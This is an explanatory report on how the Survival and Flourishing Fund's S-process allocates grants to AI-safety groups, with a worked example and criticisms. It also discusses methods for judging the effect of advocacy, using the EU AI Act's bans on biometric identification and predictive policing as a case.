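1. An applicant fills in one form, which also requests a "speculation grant", a smaller sum that the fund can pay quickly. People chosen by Tallinn or one of the fund's advisers decide on these. A recommender, as the fund calls its judges, can bring in an application that got no speculation grant. But more than 95 percent of the applications evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026).
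2. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant they might support. The curve shows how much good another dollar would do, given how much the group already has from the round. In the 2021 version, recommenders set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the line between them.
3. A program gives each recommender a share of the budget and spends it in small steps. At each turn, it puts that recommender's next $1,000 or so wherever their curves show the highest remaining value.
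4. The recommenders look at the result, read one another's notes, meet to argue about their disagreements and revise their curves. The program runs again after every change.
5. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he would trust each of them with further money. He can also adjust the final grants.

### An example with $1 million

Suppose a donor has $1 million and trusts two recommenders, A and B, equally, so each directs $500,000. Three groups have applied. The value each recommender assigns to a dollar falls in a straight line from the first dollar a group receives to the last useful one. A recommender who scores one dollar 10 and another 5 thinks the first does twice as much good.

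| Group | A's first dollar | A's last useful dollar | B's first dollar | B's last useful dollar | First result | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 10 | $1,000,000 | 4 | $400,000 | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Watchdog | 6 | $300,000 | 8 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Campaign group | 0 | none | 10 | $500,000 | $300,000 | $350,000 |

A gives all its money to the evaluator at first. A's value for the evaluator drops by one point with every $100,000, but it is still 5 when the money runs out, which is higher than A's value for the watchdog. B starts with the campaign group. After $100,000, B's value for that group has fallen to 8, the same as for the watchdog, so B splits the remaining $400,000 evenly between them.

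A committee that needed both members' approval would have given the campaign group nothing, because A thinks it useless. Here it gets $300,000.

During the discussion, B mentions that another foundation has just given the evaluator $500,000. Both recommenders move their curves, because the fund's first dollar would now be the evaluator's 500,001st. A values that dollar at 5, below the 6 A gives the watchdog. When the program runs again, the evaluator gets $400,000, the watchdog $250,000 and the campaign group $350,000. A and B now share the watchdog's grant, with A paying $100,000.

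Then the donor decides that A has the better judgement and moves $100,000 from B's share to A's. The grants stay the same, because A pays more of the watchdog's grant and B pays less. The campaign group would lose money only if the donor moved more than $150,000. When recommenders favour some of the same groups, a donor's opinion of the recommenders has less effect on the grants.

### What METR received

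In 2025 the fund had twelve recommenders. Six were in a main track, three in a track concerned with freedom and three in one concerned with fairness, and all of them could fund any eligible applicant. The program also averaged everyone's curves to create an artificial thirteenth recommender. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) shows how METR's $548,000 was made up:

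- $192,000 from the main track
- $265,000 from the freedom track
- $15,000 from the fairness track
- $76,000 from the averaged recommender

METR had already received $120,000 of this as a speculation grant. The other $428,000 was a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only if METR raised as much from other donors by 30 September 2026. METR almost certainly met that condition, since it announced $71 million in commitments in August 2026, but neither METR nor Tallinn seems to have announced whether METR claimed the money.

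For the same reason, the pledge probably brought METR little new money. A person who gave METR $10,000 in July 2026, hoping to double the gift, would have added nothing to what Tallinn paid, because METR's large donors were enough to release the whole pledge. The offer may have been more persuasive a year earlier, before METR received the large commitments.

Applicants choose their own matching rate, and the program raises the scores of those who choose a matching pledge, to reflect the outside money they must raise. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group, chose a rate of 25 cents per outside dollar, so it must raise $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. An applicant already confident of raising that much would lose nothing by choosing such a low rate. The program could then credit the pledge with attracting money the applicant would have raised anyway.

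### What the method does well

Encode's grant in the same round shows how an applicant can benefit when recommenders do not have to agree. The freedom track supplied $504,000 of its $516,000 and the main track only $12,000. If all twelve recommenders had voted on Encode, it might have received very little. The fund says its system favours applicants whom at least one recommender is excited about. It also marks grants that other recommenders have publicly disowned. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, was recommended for $667,000 although at least two recommenders had publicly disowned the grant.

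The S-process also makes overfunding easier to see than an ordinary grant process does. The Secure AI Project, one of SB 53's sponsors, had received a speculation grant of $520,000 and kept it all, although the recommenders' curves justified only $383,000. Such overpayments came to about $590,000 across the 2025 round. The curves can also show where more money would be useful. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), the fund published recommendations beyond what Tallinn was giving, so that other donors could fund them.

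The process also limits how far staff can steer a donor. Foundation staff share a reputation and have reason to appear united to the donor, whereas the fund's recommenders compete for the donor's trust. One recommender felt free to publish a harsh review of the fund in 2026, while the round was still under way.

But Tallinn, the donor, sets how much each recommender directs, so a group's funding depends on his opinion of the recommenders who favour it as well as on their opinion of the group. The three freedom-track recommenders directed $14 million in 2025, though the fund had expected them to direct $2 million to $4 million. The three fairness-track recommenders directed $1.8 million, slightly less than the planned minimum. The announcement doesn't explain the difference.

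### Exact-looking guesses

The harsh review, *SFF is very suboptimal*, is by a recommender named Zach. He reports that a smart, experienced colleague's curves initially implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million. When Zach objected, the colleague raised the limit for some of them. Another recommender, who thought he might be that colleague, said the figures had made more sense in context but endorsed the rest of the review. Either way, a hastily entered number could have decided whether a large group got another million dollars. The program calculates grants to the nearest thousand, which makes the results look much better founded than the curves behind them.

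Zach also thinks several recommenders left the settings for matching pledges at their default values. He complains that recommenders pay too little attention to how long an applicant's money will last, or to whether Good Ventures would have funded the applicant anyway. In the example above, the evaluator's grant fell by $100,000 only because B happened to know about the other foundation.

Lack of time makes the guesses worse. The fund asked recommenders for about 30 hours each. By Zach's account, it also told them to spend one hour scoring their interest in 150 to 200 applications, which is about 20 seconds each. They then had to evaluate at least 50. If they had skipped the meetings and spent all 30 hours on those 50, they would have had 36 minutes for each. Zach thinks he read no application in full.

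The head of the company that runs the process replied that recommenders needed only to skim all the proposals and could divide the detailed work among themselves. There were about 200 proposals, up from about 120 the year before. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has been a recommender four times, has consistently spent more than the 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt short of time in 2026. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he writes that the process was "clearly breaking down" under so many applications.

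People who are short of time rely on reputation, and in a small field they often know the applicants. Beth Barnes was a recommender in 2021, before the team she led became METR. Two of the main track's six recommenders in 2025, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which received a recommendation for $1.6 million that year, nearly all of it from the freedom track. The 2021 rules required recommenders to declare conflicts of interest and barred them from funding groups they had ties to. Such rules don't stop recommenders from making a good impression on colleagues during the weeks they spend discussing applicants together.

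Recommenders who know the applicants are also harder to fool. Some recommenders try to attract applicants from outside their own networks. Liron Shapira, a podcaster and 2026 recommender, urged his audience to apply in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026). He described Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and told listeners they could "take some of Anthropic's money and use it for good". However, an applicant unknown to everyone who awards speculation grants will seldom reach the recommenders.

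Zach still thinks the grants produce more than half the value that a better system could get from the same budget. He placed his hopes in a new platform launched in July 2026 by Oliver Habryka, who had worked on the fund's software. Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, explains that it keeps the S-process but lets judges ignore applications outside their expertise, and treats a matching pledge like any other part of the case for a grant. The platform is due to run a round every three months, compared with the fund's one main round a year. Participating donors split the cost of a group they all like. If one would fund it up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000.

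Judges on the platform earn 2 percent of the money they direct. This pays for more careful work, but it also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. The platform's first grants had been decided by November, according to Lightcone Commons. It is too early to say whether they were better than the fund's.

There is no evidence yet that either system can use its results to improve. The fund changes its recommenders every round, and a past grantee has to apply again from the beginning. Zach points out that nobody is responsible for following a group from one year to the next. A recommender who draws a curve for a watchdog in 2027 will need to know what it achieved with its 2025 grant, and will probably have to rely on the watchdog's own account.

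### Why advocacy is hard to measure

Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt explained why the results of advocacy are hard to judge in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy*, a 2011 essay for foundations that pay for campaigns. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can count the nets and compare villages that got them with villages that didn't, but a group campaigning for a law has no second legislature to use as a comparison.

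Many people work on any important law, and most of them will claim credit if it passes. Encode, for example, had two fellow sponsors on SB 53, and the governor's experts had already recommended something similar. Results can also take decades. A group may spend nine years preparing an argument that becomes popular after a scandal in the tenth, and a donor who reviewed the group in its fifth year might have stopped funding it.

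Opponents also adapt much faster than mosquitoes do. When a tactic works, they prepare a response, so a campaign that succeeded in one state may fail when a group copies it in the next. A group can also do excellent work and lose because its opponents spent ten times as much. Even after a group wins, opponents can weaken the law while officials are putting it into practice.

Teles and Schmitt therefore advise donors to judge advocates rather than campaigns. A donor should ask whether an organisation notices changes, revises its plans, and has the respect of allies and opponents. Because most campaigns fail for reasons nobody controls, the donor should also assess the results of many grants together. Evaluators need good contacts and political experience more than statistical training.

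This advice suits unrestricted grants and the S-process, where recommenders mostly back whole organisations. But it relies heavily on reputation, which is easiest to earn among people who already share one's views. A donor who wants to know whether a group deserved credit for a particular result needs a way to check.

### Contribution analysis and process tracing

Contribution analysis, developed by the Canadian evaluation specialist John Mayne, assumes that a project was one cause among several. The researcher writes down each step by which the project was supposed to work, and what else could have produced the result. The researcher then collects evidence on each step, and gathers more where the explanation is weakest. At best, this shows that the project probably made a difference. It can't show how large the difference was.

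Process tracing is a method from political science for testing explanations of a single event. The researcher works out what traces each explanation should have left, then looks for them. Some traces must be present if the explanation is true. For example, if a legislator's proposal was finished before a group first contacted anyone, the group didn't cause it. Other traces are rare but provide strong evidence when found, such as an email in which the legislator's assistant thanks the group for the wording.

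The choice of evidence matters when judging whether a group's lobbying worked. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the lobbying changed a law, then finds an unusual phrase from the group's draft in the law. If such a phrase would turn up in 60 percent of cases where lobbying worked and 10 percent of cases where it didn't, the chance rises to 80 percent. Annual reports are full of open letters, but finding only that the group published one before the vote would raise the chance from 40 to just 43 percent, if groups do that in, say, 95 percent of cases where lobbying works and 85 percent of those where it doesn't.

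These percentages are guesses too, like the recommenders' curves. They are useful mainly because a critic can see which of them to dispute.

### Who won the Parliament's bans?

Somebody might claim that foundation-funded groups won two changes in the European Parliament's position on the EU's AI Act. This example shows how the two methods work. The European AI & Society Fund credits its grantees with improving the Act. In June 2023 Parliament adopted its position for the final negotiations, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. It wanted to ban predictive policing, as well as live facial recognition and other remote biometric identification in public places. Predictive policing software uses people's profiles, locations or past offences to estimate who will commit a crime. The European Commission's original proposal had allowed police to use live identification for certain purposes and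 had only regulated predictive policing.

The evidence in favour is substantial:

- European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, called for a ban on biometric mass surveillance in May 2020, eleven months before the Commission published its proposal.
- The campaign group Fair Trials published a report on predictive policing in Europe, *Automating Injustice*, in September 2021. Seven months later, the Parliament's two lead negotiators put a ban on it in their draft.
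- In November 2021 more than a hundred organisations asked for both bans in a joint statement. Panoptykon, which held one of the European fund's first grants, helped write it.
- When the centre-right group tried to restore exceptions for live identification just before the vote in June 2023, the Parliament refused.

There is also evidence against it:

- A petition against biometric mass surveillance collected about 80,000 signatures, when an official European citizens' initiative needs a million. So the groups had not shown the legislators that many voters cared.
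- The same coalition asked the Parliament to ban predictive systems that governments use against migrants, and it declined. Well-organised requests were evidently not enough by themselves.

At least four rival explanations could account for much of the result:

- The EU's data protection authorities called for both bans in a joint opinion in June 2021, and legislators may well have given more weight to them than to campaigners.
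- The Parliament had already opposed predictive policing and called for strict limits on facial recognition in a resolution of October 2021, so a majority may not have needed persuading.
- Scandals had changed the debate. One was about Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. Another, over child benefits, had brought down the Dutch government in January 2021.
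- Legislators knew that national governments would insist on exceptions for the police, so they had a reason to begin with a strong demand.

The rival explanations are not fully separate from the groups' work. The campaign against facial recognition was more than a year old when the data protection authorities wrote their opinion, and Amnesty International had documented the racial profiling in the Dutch benefits system. But officials had also considered a temporary ban on facial recognition in public places early on, in a Commission draft that leaked in January 2020.

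The groups probably contributed to both bans. The evidence is stronger for predictive policing, where the Parliament added a prohibition that the Commission had left out, soon after Fair Trials had supplied examples in a report. But the data protection authorities had asked for the same ban before that report came out. The evidence doesn't show that the groups "won" either ban. Supporting that claim would require comparing the groups' private drafts with the amendments legislators proposed, and interviewing assistants on the losing side, who have no reason to flatter the campaigners.

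Even then, the foundations' credit would be smaller than the groups'. The campaign on facial recognition began before the European fund paid its first grants, so somebody would have campaigned without it. The fund can still claim to have helped the campaign continue and grow, and the grantees' reports of new staff support that.

### What survived

National governments insisted on exceptions, and the final law of 2024 is much weaker than the Parliament's position. Police may use live biometric identification to look for victims of certain crimes and missing people, to prevent terrorist attacks or other imminent threats to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They normally need permission from a court or an independent authority first, and their country must have passed a law allowing this. The final law bans live identification only for the police, while the Parliament wanted to ban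 it for everyone.

The ban on predictive policing survived in a narrower form. It applies to predictions about a person based "solely" on profiling or personality traits. A police force can argue that its software also uses verifiable facts about past conduct, or that it predicts where crimes will happen rather than who will commit them.

Both bans have applied since February 2025. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 left them in place but postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. High-risk systems include many police systems that the bans don't cover, such as those that search recorded footage for faces. The safeguards for these police systems were due in August 2026 and will now start in December 2027.

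A donor who reviewed the campaign in June 2023 would have judged it a major success, and one who reviewed it six months later would have called it a partial defeat. In 2026, it might be fairest to say that Europe has two narrow bans it might not otherwise have had, and that the groups are still waiting for much of the rest of what they campaigned for. A grant report due after twelve months can't show how the results changed over those years.

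### Measures for an evaluator or a watchdog

Evaluators and watchdogs are easier to judge than campaigners, because others can check their findings. A donor could count how many of a group's important findings other people later confirm. AI Forensics' work on Grok and Johnston's on Acutus both left evidence that outsiders could examine. This measure would favour careful groups, and a donor using it would have recognised Midas as a good group when Midas had one employee.

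Scoring groups by whether others confirm their findings could also mislead donors. A group can raise its score by reporting only what is easy to confirm, such as a missing document on a company's website. The most valuable findings may be impossible for anyone else to check, like those in METR's redacted report on Anthropic. Confirmation also means less when it comes from friends who used the same data. And if a group correctly warns of a danger and the company then fixes it, the warning will look like a false alarm. Donors should ask who tried to check a finding and whether they could have proved it wrong, and should list findings that nobody could test separately.

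Changes in a company's conduct are closer to what donors want. A watchdog could list every fault it reported and note whether the company corrected it. But the company may have already planned the correction, or may make a minor change to end the criticism. For example, the start-up that Johnston pressed to test its models published an acceptable use policy, which a careless list would count as a success. The list could just as easily understate the watchdog's effect, because it would miss companies that behave well for fear of exposure.

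A watchdog with many small findings could measure its own effect. Suppose it finds 20 outdated or missing safety documents at different companies. It immediately publishes ten of the cases, chosen at random, and holds back the other ten for three months. If companies correct six of the published cases and four of the others in that time, publicity probably accounts for about two of the six corrections. Twenty cases are too few to be sure, but the watchdog could repeat this every year. It would be wrong to delay publishing a fault that put people in danger.

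Use by regulators is the easiest of these measures to document. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties pointed out errors in the Commission's instructions on AI standards, and the Commission corrected them, a change a researcher could easily trace from the letter to the new text. "The OpenAI Files" is harder to judge because attorneys general don't usually say what they read. Officials may also cite a report because it supports what they had already decided, while a report that stopped them from making a mistake leaves no citation. If donors counted citations, groups would have a reason to write what regulators want to hear, and those that criticise regulators would score badly.

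A group could make all three measures more reliable by writing down, before it publishes, what it expects the company or regulator to do anyway. If Midas had recorded in May 2025 that it expected OpenAI to keep its caps on investors' profits without any pressure, or to drop them whatever anyone said, donors could now judge the report against that forecast. This would take about an hour for each project. The group could give its donor the forecasts in a sealed file, so that the company did not learn which criticisms the group expected to fail.

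Formal studies cost much more. If a researcher spent sixty days tracing one campaign, at the €675 a day that the European fund offered for its study of technical skills, the study would cost €40,500, more than half of what an average Build grant pays a group in a year. The seven or eight foundations behind a large coalition could share one study of the whole campaign, and pay for it separately from their grants so that no group had to give up staff time. They should commission it three or four years after the vote, and ask the researcher to interview the coalition's opponents first.
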